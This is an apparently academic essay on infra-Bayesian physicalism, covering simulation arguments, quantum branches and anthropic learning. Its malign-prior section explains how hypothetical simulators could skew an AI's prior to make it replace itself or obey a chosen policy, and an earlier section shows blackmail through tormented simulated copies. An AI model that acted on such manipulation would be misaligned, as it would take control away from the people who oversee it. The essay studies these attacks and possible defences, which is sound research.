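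Another problem is that Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from the physics we observe. If we are in a simulation, we have no obvious reason to think the simulators' world has the same physics. Carlsmith therefore defends a version of the argument that doesn't use the estimates. In his example, God creates nine simulated people and one unsimulated person in white rooms, writes a different number on each person's hand, and tells them all this. You see a 3. You should be 90% confident that you are simulated, because a simulated person was as likely to get the 3 as an unsimulated one. Similarly, if you were sure that 999,999 in every million people like you were simulated, you could give at most a one in a million chance to being unsimulated.

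### One computation in two settings

Suppose that the ten people in the white rooms all run the same program and have no numbers on their hands. As with the ten blank rooms, the universe then realises a single computation, and an IBP agent's beliefs do not include a probability that it is the unsimulated run. By the duplication result, removing the nine simulated runs leaves the agent's beliefs about computations unchanged, even though the fraction of runs that are simulated falls from 9/10 to 0.

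The fraction doesn't determine the agent's bets either. Suppose each of the ten can buy a ticket for £p that pays £1 if its owner is unsimulated, and all of them then learn whether they are simulated. There are now two distinct lives, because the nine simulated runs share one. An agent that adds up the results of distinct lives gains £(1 − p) in the unsimulated life and loses £p in the simulated one, so it pays up to £0.50. It would pay the same if there were nine billion simulations, whereas under Bostrom's principle the ticket would then be almost worthless.

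If God writes the numbers on their hands, there are ten distinct lives, and the agent's limit drops to 10p, which matches Bostrom's principle. The result depends on such details, as it does in Sleeping Beauty, so an agent that adds up lives and has a human's detailed memories would bet roughly according to the fraction.

Simulations can also affect whether the agent exists. Carlsmith reports an argument by Shulman and Xu that SIA strongly favours worlds in which a powerful civilisation simulates many people at our stage. Whether IBP also favours these worlds depends on the kind of simulation. If the simulators generate new histories at random, each simulation is another chance for the universe to run the agent, and IBP favours such worlds up to the same limit as in the thousand planets example. If they only replay their own past, the agent appears in the replays only if it appeared in the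 original, so a million replays leave IBP's odds unchanged but multiply SIA's by about a million.

IBP agents also can't prefer a thing to a simulation of it. On AXRP, Filan described a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical one, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. He asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical but sofas if it is fundamentally quantum. Kosoy replied that it couldn't, because its loss depends on which computations run and what they output, not on what runs them. An IBP agent that wants paperclips therefore wants the universe to run simulations of worlds full of paperclips. She said that people may find this objectionable, or liberating because they don't need to know what the world is ultimately made of to decide what they value.

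This indifference depends on how the hypothesis describes physical events, a condition Kosoy doesn't mention. Suppose a program T calculates where a thrown ball will land, and the agent hasn't worked out the answer. If a computer runs T and displays the result, the universe runs T. If someone throws a real ball instead, and the hypothesis is that it lands wherever T's output indicates, the landing place depends on T, so the universe again runs T. But if the hypothesis just gives the landing place as a number, the universe isn't guaranteed to run T. An agent that wants T to run could then prefer a simulated throw to a real one.

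### Simulations that stop or change

Suppose someone accurately simulates the first five days of the agent's ten-day life, after which the simulation either stops or departs from reality. The agent's loss is the number of bad days. One of the first five days is bad, and three of the last five are bad in the original world. Kosoy and Appel don't calculate these cases, but the results follow from the best-off rule, which assigns the worst possible future to a copy that stops.

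| What the simulation does after day five | Agent's loss if the original also runs | Agent's loss if the simulation is the only run |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 4 | 6 |
| Gives the copy only good days | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the copy only bad days | 4 | 6 |

When the original also runs, stopping the simulation does not change the value of any IBP loss function, because the simulated history is just the beginning of the original one.

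Now suppose that on day five the agent can do a day of unpleasant work that would prevent the three later bad days, lowering its loss in the original world from 4 to 2. Consider a selfish person who follows Bostrom's principle and believes that, besides the original, a million simulations of her exist and will all stop tonight. She is almost certain that she has no tomorrow, so she takes the day off. An IBP agent with the same beliefs does the work, because its history continues in the original world. It has a reason to take the day off only if it might exist *solely* in a simulation that stops tonight, where working would raise its loss from 6 to 7. Even then, it works unless that hypothesis has a weight above 2/3.

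Simulators can influence the agent with promises. Suppose they promise the simulated copy five good days if it spends day five on an unpleasant task for them. If the agent does the task, the original's loss rises to 5, but the simulated copy's loss is only 2, and only the copy's loss counts. If the agent refuses, its loss is 4. A follower of Bostrom's principle who believed there was one such simulation would give herself a 1/2 chance of being in it. Her expected loss from doing the task would be ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5, only slightly better than 4. The simulators would have to run a great many simulations to influence her as strongly as one influences the IBP agent.

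Threats are less effective. Suppose the simulators will give the copy five bad days unless the agent does the task. Obeying gives the agent a loss of 5, while refusing leaves its best-off copy, the original, with a loss of 4. It therefore refuses, unless it thinks it might exist only in the simulation. Adding up distinct lives wouldn't make it obey either, because under the monotonicity principle an extra life can't make things worse. But Ogren's version of IBP, which removes that principle, allows an agent to judge an outcome by its worst-off copy. Such an agent would obey, because refusing would leave the tormented copy with a loss of 6, so others could use tormented copies to blackmail it.

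### When the agent simulates itself

An agent with a computer can run its own program. Kosoy and Appel remark that an IBP agent that does this should expect to experience the simulation, whereas a Cartesian agent would treat it as something happening on a screen. To prove that IBP agrees with the ordinary theory for an agent with a computer, they therefore have to assume that the programs the computer runs are independent of the agent's own program.

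Without this assumption, a selfish agent can, after day five, feed its program a made-up continuation in which every day is good, one observation at a time. This invented life counts as real, and the simulated copy has a loss of 1. The agent would accept five bad days in the original world to get the computer it needs for this, because its loss would still fall from 4 to 1. On AXRP, Kosoy describes a selfish agent as one that wants its source code to run on an input such as having a nice bath and eating tasty food, and the simulation provides that kind of input.

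Simulations run by other people can have a similar effect. Suppose a benefactor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he gives the agent a fortune, and the agent's loss is 1. On heads, he gives the agent nothing, and its loss is 4, but he simulates the rest of the life it would have had with the fortune. The agent's expected loss is 2.5 in the ordinary theory. In IBP, the expected loss is only 1, because some copy of the agent enjoys the fortune however the coin lands.

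Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a selfish agent simulated in a counterfactual can incur the loss for that counterfactual. They call this an artefact and suggest two ways to avoid it. If the predictor stops all its simulations, the simulated copies aren't the best-off ones, so they don't count. Alternatively, a non-selfish loss function could count only the copies in "baseline reality".

The second suggestion is hard to combine with indifference between a thing and its simulation. One of their loss functions counts a history only if the universe also runs a program for the world around the agent. This would exclude a simulation that only feeds the agent made-up observations, but would still include one that simulates the agent's whole world.

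### The malign-prior argument

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that simulators could manipulate the weights of simulation hypotheses, which have so far been taken as given. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, which includes every program that could have produced the agent's data and gives shorter ones more weight, as AIXI's prior does.

Xu (2020) explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A universe with simple laws takes very few bits to specify. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a grid of cells following a short rule can produce very complex patterns. Some of these universes probably contain agents with goals. If these agents realise that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the Solomonoff prior, they have a reason to simulate that person's data and then alter it.

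Kosoy explained on AXRP why a Cartesian AI would take these simulations seriously. The true hypothesis needs a long bridge rule to pick out the pixels of one camera. The simulators can write the same pixel values into whatever is easiest to describe in their own universe, such as their equivalent of electron spins, so the simulation hypothesis needs a much shorter bridge rule. If the rule is 100 bits shorter, the odds of the simulation are multiplied by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. As long as the simulators copy our world accurately, both hypotheses predict the same pixels, so no observation can correct the odds.

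The simulators then choose when to depart from reality. In Kosoy's example, they make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. The prediction is false, but by the time the AI could find out, the replacement is in control. Filan added that the simulators could make the AI expect disaster if it departs from a policy they have chosen, so it never tests the prediction. Restricting the AI to forecasting doesn't solve the problem, because a false forecast can lead people to do something irreversible.

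IBP removes the 100-bit advantage because the agent looks for its own source code under both hypotheses, so neither needs a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel conclude that simulators can still attack an IBP agent, but that the simulators' hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. They hope this will make it possible to defend the agent with "consensus" algorithms, which, roughly, let it act only when its plausible hypotheses agree.

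The simulators could still have an advantage if their physics is simpler than ours. A 10-bit difference gives their universe prior odds of 1,024 to 1 over ours, but these must be multiplied by the chance that its inhabitants simulate this agent on exactly this history. The simulators also no longer have to guess which part of their universe the prior will use as data, because a run of the agent's program counts wherever it occurs. But they now have to run that exact program, whereas before they only had to produce the right pixels.

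The simulators can also increase the effect of the agent's choice on its loss under their hypothesis. Suppose the agent initially considers the true hypothesis 20 times as likely as the simulators' hypothesis. Replacing itself would add 0.4 to its loss under the true hypothesis but reduce it by 10 under the simulators' hypothesis. The expected reduction is 10/21, or about 0.48, and the expected increase is 0.4 × 20/21, or about 0.38. The agent therefore replaces itself even though it considers the simulation unlikely.

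Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents can't disagree in the way that makes the attack possible. By Aumann's agreement theorem, two people with the same prior can't disagree about a probability if their opinions are common knowledge. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. An AI and its user can therefore have the same evidence from different points of view, and only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, but neither she nor Appel has published a proof.

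Decision weights are one obstacle to such a theorem. Suppose the simulators run the AI but not its user. The simulation hypothesis can then affect the AI's choices, while a selfish user who also follows IBP ignores it because she doesn't exist in the universe it describes. The AI and the user could therefore act on different hypotheses even if they had the same prior. A theorem that ruled out the attack would have to cover universes that contain only one of them, or the AI would need a loss function that gives it no reason to care about such universes.

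### Objections to the argument

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth explains that he used to think a correct prior couldn't be under attack, because if it gives weight to simulators, then so should we. He has since partly changed his mind. Kosoy's point about agreement answers this objection in the Cartesian case. The AI is confident because its hypotheses give its own camera a special role, and its user has no reason to share that confidence. The objection is stronger against the attacks that remain possible in IBP. If a universe with simpler physics really would contain people who simulate the agent, the agent may be right to give that universe some weight.

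In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the simulators, who live inside programs, can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They would have to understand it well enough to control its predictions without being able to calculate them. A reply to nostalgebraist argues that this situation is common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency, and that the simulators need only predict the data more efficiently than the algorithm they are trying to influence.

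This reply works best for computable approximations to the prior. A comment on Wyeth's essay points out that any real system would have to use an approximation, and that the argument may or may not cover approximations. The comment adds that the example of hostile simulators could fail in many ways once someone tried to formalise it.

Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general simulation argument works without the Solomonoff prior. If he is right, removing the bridge-rule penalty solves only part of the problem. IBP would still block any version that depends on the number of identical simulated copies, but not one that depends on what the simulators offer.

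### Algorithmic idealism

Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* also rejects Bostrom's indifference principle, but for a different reason. In Müller's account, an agent's *self state* is an abstract pattern that contains everything there is to say about the agent at a given moment. The agent moves at random from one self state to another, with probabilities that match the predictions of a universal method of induction. Nothing outside the current self state affects these probabilities.

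On this view, you are the pattern and are not located in any one of the brains or computers that contain it. It makes sense to ask whether you are in a simulation or in the world it simulates only if information from outside gets into the simulation. For example, the Moon might vanish and your creator's face appear in its place. Müller argues that this is unlikely however many simulations contain you, because induction from your past predicts that the Moon will stay where it is.

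IBP and algorithmic idealism agree that the number of copies doesn't matter, but disagree about what simulators can do to the people they simulate. Müller compares an isolated simulation to a film rather than a zoo, since destroying a film doesn't hurt its characters. In algorithmic idealism, switching off a simulation that contains a woman called Charlie doesn't change her self state, so she goes on experiencing her world. In IBP, switching off the simulation ends Charlie's life if nothing else in the universe runs her later history.

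Müller's theory and IBP also differ on what happens when someone interferes with a simulation. Suppose you add a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the simulated Charlie's house. According to Müller, Charlie will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, and the figure on your screen becomes a "probabilistic changeling", a conscious being with Charlie's memories whose experiences Charlie was very unlikely to have. In IBP, the computer has run Charlie's program on a history that includes the rabbit, so Charlie has seen it.

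Müller's account is vulnerable to the malign-prior argument. In his simplest model, the predictions of Solomonoff induction determine what actually happens to you. If Christiano is right that simulators can dominate the Solomonoff prior, they would control your future experiences as well as your expectations. Müller's assurance about the Moon therefore depends on Solomonoff induction behaving like ordinary induction, which Christiano disputes. Müller notes that the claim about simulations still needs a rigorous proof in a specific model, and he wants to replace the simplest model because it doesn't allow an agent to forget anything.

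He begins and ends with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and restart them in a simulation. He advises the patient to be hopeful, because they may well experience the simulated world, although a complicated paradise designed around their wishes is less likely than a world with simple laws. They may not have needed to pay, because that world exists as a mathematical structure whatever the company does. If the patient is an IBP agent, the complexity of the paradise doesn't matter, but the payment does. Their history resumes where it stopped if the company or something else in the universe runs the simulation, and otherwise they die.

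## Are the branches of quantum mechanics copies of the agent?

Quantum physics may copy an agent even if no one simulates it. Before a measurement, a particle can be in a superposition, which combines states that would give different results. On the Copenhagen interpretation, measuring the particle collapses the superposition and leaves only the state that matches the result. On the many-worlds interpretation, the superposition never collapses. The observer becomes part of it, and the universe splits into branches, each with a version of the observer who saw a different result.

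If all these versions are runs of the agent's program, they are diverged copies, and the best-off rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose a quantum coin determines whether an agent becomes rich or poor. One copy becomes rich, and the rule counts only that copy, so the agent would accept any gamble with at least one good outcome.

Giving the branches equal probability doesn't work either. If a measurement gives 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, there is one branch for each result, and an observer who thought she was equally likely to be in each would expect to see 0 only half the time. Supporters of many worlds therefore try to derive the right probabilities from principles about partial belief. Steeger and Read report that supporters disagree about how to do this, and that critics consider every such derivation circular.

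### A value for every observable

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* assumes the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, rather than deriving it. The paper then examines which versions of the agent the universe runs under that assumption.

The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step it observes its environment and writes the observation and its action on the tape, and the action changes the environment. The tape and the environment are both quantum systems, and their wavefunction never collapses.

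An observable is a quantity that could in principle be measured on the agent and environment together. The contents of the tape are one example. Another is whether the whole system is in a particular superposition, although nobody could measure this in practice. A physical state in the model assigns a value to every observable at once. For each policy, the values of any one observable follow the Born rule. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for observables that nobody can measure together, such as position and momentum, so the hypothesis leaves all correlations between observables to Knightian uncertainty. The agent is also completely uncertain about its own policy. The bridge transform then identifies which of the agent's responses physics determines, and so which versions of the agent the universe runs.

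In 2022, before anyone had worked out the details, Kosoy told Filan that she expected an IBP agent to find one copy of everything, with ordinary randomness and no multiverse. She reasoned that the agent considers the worst case, which under the monotonicity principle is the one with the fewest computations. The correlations that matter are therefore those of a "lazy" universe, which runs as few computations as the Born rule allows. She thought several copies would exist only if the agent did something strange to itself, such as taking the place of Schrödinger's cat.

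### One measurement, two copies

Kosoy's expectation was wrong, at least for an agent with only two possible actions. The counterexample is a quantum version of the agent that sees a coin and moves left (L) or right (R). The agent measures a particle that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then moves. Its policies are again LL, LR, RL and RR, with the response to 0 written first.

If the tape were the only observable, physics would settle just one response, as it did with the ordinary coin. But the model also includes an observable that asks whether the whole system is in the superposition that policy LL produces, the one that RR produces, or neither. The Born rule gives these probabilities:

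| Answer | Under LL | Under LR | Under RL | Under RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superposition from LL | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The superposition from RR | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent follows LL, so that the answer is always the first one. If the universe doesn't run both the copy that saw 0 and the copy that saw 1, physics must leave some policy other than LL open. The hypothesis allows LR with this answer a probability of at most 1/4, so the constant map to LR shows that physics can leave LR open with probability at most 1/4. The limit is also 1/4 for RL, and it is 0 for RR, so physics leaves another policy open with probability at most 1/2. With probability at least 1/2, then, physics settles both responses and the universe runs both copies.

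The post also refutes the claim that IBP and the Copenhagen interpretation give each history the same probability. Under Copenhagen, the agent sees 0 with probability 1/2. In IBP, the probability that no copy sees 0 is at most about 0.13, so the universe runs a copy that sees 0 with probability at least 0.87. The same is true of the copy that sees 1. The probability that at least one of the two copies doesn't run is therefore at most 0.27, so both run with probability at least 0.73.

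The probabilities in the table stay the same even if other things in the room record the result. In the usual account, such records separate the branches for practical purposes, a process called decoherence. But the model's observables cover the entire universe, including the records.

Having more actions to choose from may matter more. With three actions, four policies differ from LL in exactly one response, and each allows at most 1/4 for the first answer. These limits now add up to 1, so this observable no longer implies that a second copy exists. The post suggests that both refuted claims may hold in the limit as the number of actions grows very large, but proves neither. Real agents have far more than two actions, so Kosoy's expectation could still be nearly right for them.

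### How much an unlikely branch counts

What does hold in general is a pair of bounds, Theorem 4.19. Let p be the Copenhagen probability of an event, where an event is any set of histories. Then

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ highest probability that the universe runs no copy in the event ≤ 1 − p.

The upper bound comes from reading the tape alone. That gives 1 − p, and adding more observables can only lower the figure.

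The lower bound comes from comparing the agent's policy with a second policy that differs only in what it does within the event. Because the event has a small weight, the two policies lead to nearly the same quantum state. No measurement can give distributions further apart than √(p(2 − p)), so the distributions for every observable overlap by at least 1 − √(p(2 − p)). The hypothesis puts no limits on correlations, so physics can leave both policies open throughout this overlap.

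Subtracting each bound from 1 gives a range for the guaranteed probability, the lowest probability that the universe runs some copy in the event.

| Copenhagen probability of the event | Guaranteed probability of a run, at least | Guaranteed probability of a run, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99995 |

There is therefore almost no guarantee that the universe runs an event that is very unlikely under the Born rule. This is weaker than saying that the universe almost certainly doesn't run it, because the original bridge transform never rules out a run. The difference matters little for decisions, since the agent plans for the worst case and can't rely on a copy getting lucky in a very unlikely branch.

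However, agreement with the Born rule is only rough. A one-in-a-million event can have a guaranteed probability of up to about 1 in 700, and the measurement with two actions reaches this limit. The post mentions this only for p = 1/2, but the same reasoning works for any p. If the event would be enormously valuable, the agent could give it about 1,400 times the weight that a Copenhagen agent would.

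The bounds also show how IBP differs from counting branches. In IBP, as with the lamp, a branch matters to the extent that the physical world would change if the agent responded differently in it. Suppose the agent sees 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and that if it sees 1, it makes another measurement with nine possible results. There are then nine branches in which the agent saw 1 and one in which it saw 0. The bounds that Theorem 4.19 gives for the event "saw 1" do not change, because its total probability is still 0.1.

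Branches can still add to the number of distinct lives. After the single measurement with two actions, the expected total is at least 1.73, compared with one life after looking at a coin that had already landed. An agent that adds up distinct lives would therefore have a reason to make quantum measurements just to have more of them.

### Branches that disappear

Under Copenhagen, a history that reaches noon must continue somehow, so its probability equals the total probability of all its continuations. IBP's guarantees don't always add up like this. The post notes that the highest probability of no run can be lower for a partial history than for the set of all its completions. For instance, the universe might be guaranteed to run the noon copy with probability 0.9, but to run any of its one o'clock successors with probability only 0.8. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

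This can happen because physics may settle what the agent does at noon but, in every continuation, leave at least one of its later actions open. The post says this could loosely be described as branches disappearing, although only the guarantee has disappeared.

For a selfish agent that follows the best-off rule, the gap works like a risk of death, so a copy with no guaranteed future can't make the agent's prospects look good. Still, the gap is odd in a theory of physics, and according to the post, it needs further discussion.

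### Does luck average out?

Suppose an agent makes a single measurement and loses nothing if it sees 0 and loses 1 if it sees 1. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, its expected loss is 0.5. An IBP agent with two actions and the best-off rule loses 1 only if the universe doesn't run the copy that saw 0, so its expected loss is about 0.13. It would choose this measurement over a certain loss of 0.3. But it would choose the certain loss over the same bet on a fair coin that had already landed out of sight, because its expected loss would then be 0.5. Under the best-off rule, the measurement is partly like being copied into two rooms.

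Over many steps this advantage can fade. Theorem 4.26 concerns an agent that incurs a loss at every step and judges its whole life by the total. For any policy,

lowest expected loss under Copenhagen − error ≤ expected loss in IBP ≤ that policy's expected loss under Copenhagen,

where the error grows more slowly than the number of steps. The average loss per step of the best policy is therefore the same in both theories in the long run. The post also proves that the best IBP policy does almost as well as possible by Copenhagen standards.

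For example, suppose the agent makes 1,000 fair measurements and loses 1 each time it sees 1. Under the Born rule, the probability of a total loss of 400 or less is at most about two in a billion. By Theorem 4.19, the guaranteed probability that any copy loses so little is then at most about 0.00006. The agent therefore has to plan for a loss not far below 500, whereas if every branch fully counted, the best-off copy would see 0 every time and lose nothing.

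The theorem requires a "communicating" environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, the first measurement could put the agent in a good or bad situation permanently, and later steps could not average out the difference. The proof also assumes that each observation fully determines the environment's state.

In the model, only the first result can be irreversible in this way. A finite quantum system that repeatedly undergoes the same change eventually returns close to its starting state, so the agent can undo the effects of its later actions. Since the agent also has no control over the first result, the best policies in the two theories still agree in the long run. Real agents can die or lose everything halfway through life, and they can't wait for the universe to return to an earlier state. When an agent faces risks like these, the theorem is little evidence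 that an IBP agent would be as cautious as a Copenhagen one.

### Wigner's friend

Collapse and branching also lead to different choices when someone can measure the observer. In a thought experiment based on one by Eugene Wigner, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the entire laboratory, including the friend. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a version in which the friend also chooses an action after seeing her result. If she takes the same action whichever result she sees, the laboratory is in a definite superposition, and Wigner is certain to get the result that matches it. If she believes that her measurement collapsed the state, she expects him to get that result only half the time.

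The post describes a decision that depends on this difference. Suppose the friend always chooses action A or always chooses action B. With A, her loss is 0 if Wigner gets the matching result and 10 if he gets the other one. With B, it is 1 either way. (The numbers are again illustrative.) A friend who believes in collapse expects to lose 5 with A, so she chooses B. In IBP, the universe is certain to run the version of Wigner who sees the matching result, so the friend chooses A and loses nothing.

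The friend's two versions therefore can't simply be two separate people who split the probability. What Wigner sees depends on both versions together, so an agent that assumed it was only one of them would make the wrong choice.

### What belongs to the toy model

The model makes several simplifications. It divides the universe into an agent and an environment, a division that IBP was meant to avoid. The only programs on its list are the agent's responses, and its laws of physics refer directly to the agent's policy. In a full treatment, the hypothesis would describe physics without mentioning the agent, and the dependence on the policy would follow from a "theory of origin" that explained how the agent came to exist. Nobody has formalised such a theory. The model also uses a finite lifespan, but only for technical convenience.

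The monotonicity principle, by contrast, comes from IBP itself, so the original theory can't treat a branch containing torment as a reason against taking a quantum gamble. Ogren's version could, but one of IBP's creators warns, in a review posted under *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, that the quantum results still need rechecking for the non-monotonic theory.

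## Can an agent that is copied again and again learn what to expect?

An IBP agent chooses a policy without having to ask which copy it will turn out to be. People ask this question, and ordinary learning algorithms depend on answering a similar one, because they improve by comparing their predictions with their observations. In October 2020, a year before IBP appeared, Kosoy proposed a way for agents to learn what to expect when their environment keeps copying them. The agents are Cartesian, so they work only with their own actions and observations, and the proposal doesn't use the bridge transform.

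### The anthropic trilemma

Kosoy was answering a puzzle from *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. It describes a trick for winning the lottery. You are a computer program, and you buy a ticket and suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, shows them all the winning screen for ten seconds, and merges them back into one. If you lose, it wakes you up without copying you. The lottery is quantum, so your ticket wins in some branch, and the odds against winning are a billion to one. But if a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one, you should expect to see the winning screen, at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

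Yudkowsky lists five responses and is reluctant to accept any of them:

- The trick works, and anyone with enough computing power can steer their own future in a way that nobody else could detect.
- You should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Bostrom suggested this answer. But someone who has won at five seconds will almost certainly still have won at fifteen, so the two expectations can't both come from one probability distribution.
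- There is no fact about which person you will be in five seconds. A selfish person could then jump off a cliff without worrying, because somebody else would hit the ground.
- Extra copies add no weight. Yudkowsky objects that this leads to trouble with Boltzmann brains. He adds that the copies could each look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging.
- Copying should work as it does in quantum mechanics, where splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged. But nobody knows what the matching rule would be for programs, which can run on any number of processors.

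IBP takes the fourth way out, since it counts all runs on the same history as one. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai prefers to give up anticipation and choose policies from an updateless point of view. But he notes that many of our preferences are about experiences we anticipate, and it isn't obvious how to translate these into updateless terms. For example, it isn't clear whether someone who is going to be tortured in an hour should first make many copies of themselves who won't be.

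### Robots that multiply

In a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning, an agent's current state and action determine the chances of each possible next state. In Kosoy's *anthropic* Markov decision process, they instead determine the chances of each possible collection of next states, with one state for each robot that continues from the old one. Every robot remembers its own past, and Kosoy asks what a robot picked at random from the population would remember.

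Her first example has two states, 0 and 1, and the robots have no choices to make. A robot in state 0 becomes one robot in state 1. A robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. The example starts with one robot, in state 0. At step 2 there are two robots, one that remembers 0, 1, 0 and another that remembers 0, 1, 1. At step 3 the first has become one robot and the second has become two.

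| Step | Number of robots | Share whose memory begins 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 13 | 8/13 |

Kosoy works out the first two rows, and the other rows follow in the same way. The share settles at about 0.618, where robots with the memory 0, 1, 1 outnumber the rest by the golden ratio, 1.618 to 1.

No single probability for "0, 1, 1" is right at both step 2 and step 3, because the number of robots that remember the early events changes between the steps, even though the events themselves don't. At first, Kosoy thought this might keep a robot from ever settling on a hypothesis, because the apparent chances would keep shifting. She then found that one hypothesis works for late populations, provided there is only one action, the number of states is finite, and every state can eventually lead to every other.

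Let M(t|s) be the average number of robots in state t that come from one robot in state s. A standard theorem about matrices (Perron–Frobenius) guarantees positive numbers η, unique up to scale, such that the sum of M(t|s)η(t) over all t is the same multiple of η(s) for every s. The number η(s) measures how many descendants a robot in state s has in the long run, compared with robots in other states. The chance of going from s to t, as a robot in a late population remembers it, is

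S(t|s) = M(t|s) η(t) / [sum of M(u|s) η(u) over all states u].

In the example, η is 1 for state 0 and 1.618 for state 1. A robot in state 1 should therefore expect to see state 1 next with probability 1.618/2.618, or 0.618, and state 0 with probability 0.382.

The formula can also be applied to the machine that makes one observer on heads and ten on tails, though Kosoy doesn't do this. Suppose each robot tosses its own coin at every step and becomes one robot on heads or ten on tails. The formula gives heads a probability of 0.5/5.5 = 1/11, as SIA does. If the population began with a single robot, everyone in it shares the same first toss, so SSA gives heads on that toss a probability of 1/2. But once there are thousands of robots, about 10/11 of them will have seen tails on the latest toss in almost any population, so SSA agrees with SIA that heads on the latest toss has a probability of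 1/11.

### When the past seems to depend on the future

Kosoy's second example gives the robots a choice of three actions:

- Action *a* turns a robot in state 0 into two robots in state 0, and leaves a robot in state 1 as it is.
- Action *b* does the reverse, doubling robots in state 1 and leaving those in state 0 alone.
- Action *c* puts a robot in state 0 or state 1, each with probability 1/2.

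Suppose all the robots alternate between *c* and *a*. After *c*, half of them are in state 0 on average. Then *a* doubles that half, so two thirds of the robots remember that *c* led to state 0. If the robots alternate between *c* and *b* instead, only one third remember this. The apparent chance that *c* leads to state 0 is therefore 2/3 or 1/3, depending on whether the robots do *a* or *b* afterwards.

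No single Bayesian hypothesis of the usual Cartesian kind can describe this. Such a hypothesis bases the probability of the next observation on what has already happened, so the probability can't depend on later actions.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A predictor offers you an opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. It has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. What you find in the opaque box therefore depends on what you were going to do. Kosoy's example has no predictor, but copying after the toss changes who is left to remember it, so in a robot's memory the result of the toss also seems to depend on what the robot was going to do.

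If state 0 is a win, robots that follow *c* with *a* remember winning two thirds of their tosses instead of half. This is Yudkowsky's trick without the merging. We can include the merging by counting programs. Suppose 10 billion programs each buy a ticket and ten of them win. Five seconds after the draw, 10 trillion copies are looking at a winning screen and about 10 billion programs have lost, so roughly 99.9% of the programs have won. After the merger, ten in 10 billion have. A program drawn at random has almost certainly won before the merger and almost certainly lost after it. These are the two expectations Bostrom suggested, so Kosoy's approach comes closest to Bostrom's answer. Kosoy accepts that expectations for different times don't fit together into one distribution, and looks for a kind of hypothesis that allows this.

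### An adversary that picks the time

IBP takes its sets of measures from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning. We can picture the worst case as an adversary's choice. *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* shows how this handles Newcomb's problem. The adversary guesses the agent's policy, and the predictor fills the box to match the guess. If the agent then acts against the guess, the case counts as a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss, so a wrong guess doesn't help the adversary. That leaves only the case where the guess is right. There, an agent that leaves the $1,000 gets $1 million and one that takes both boxes gets $1,000, so the best policy is to leave the $1,000.

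Kosoy's hypothesis for the robots adds a choice of time:

1. The adversary picks a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to that time.
2. A simulation follows the whole population up to time n under the guessed policy, and picks one robot at random.
3. The agent then receives that robot's observations, one after another.
4. If the agent ever acts differently from that robot, it goes to "Nirvana", where it gets the highest possible reward at every later step. It also goes there once time n has passed.

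Nirvana plays the same role as the contradiction in Newcomb's problem. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, so it has a reason to guess the policy correctly and to pick a late time n. Suppose rewards lose 1% of their value with each step. If the adversary picks n = 500, the later steps account for less than 1% of the total value, so Nirvana hardly helps the agent.

The hypothesis contains a separate distribution for each n, so it allows both 1/2 and 2/3 for the memory 0, 1, 1. For any given time, the set includes the distribution that describes a random robot at that time. Kosoy concludes from this that the average robot will learn the hypothesis if it can be learned. The robots' average reward in a late enough population should then be at least about as high as the best worst-case reward possible under the hypothesis.

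Much of this is still conjecture, but the two examples, the formula for one action and some general results about Nirvana are established. *belief functions and decision theory* proves that a hypothesis in which the environment depends on the agent's policy can be turned into an ordinary set of environments with Nirvana added, if the hypothesis meets a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this means that when a guess about the agent's policy is wrong, the agent always has some chance of reaching a situation where it can show that. The proof counts Nirvana as an infinite reward, whereas Kosoy uses a finite one. The finite version is tidier, but it can fail to rule out wrong guesses about what the agent would do in situations that are very unlikely or very far in the future.

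Kosoy assumes the robots can learn her hypothesis, and says only that Bayesian agents "most probably" can't learn such environments. She expects the best worst case to equal the highest average reward the robots could achieve, but adds that someone should check this.

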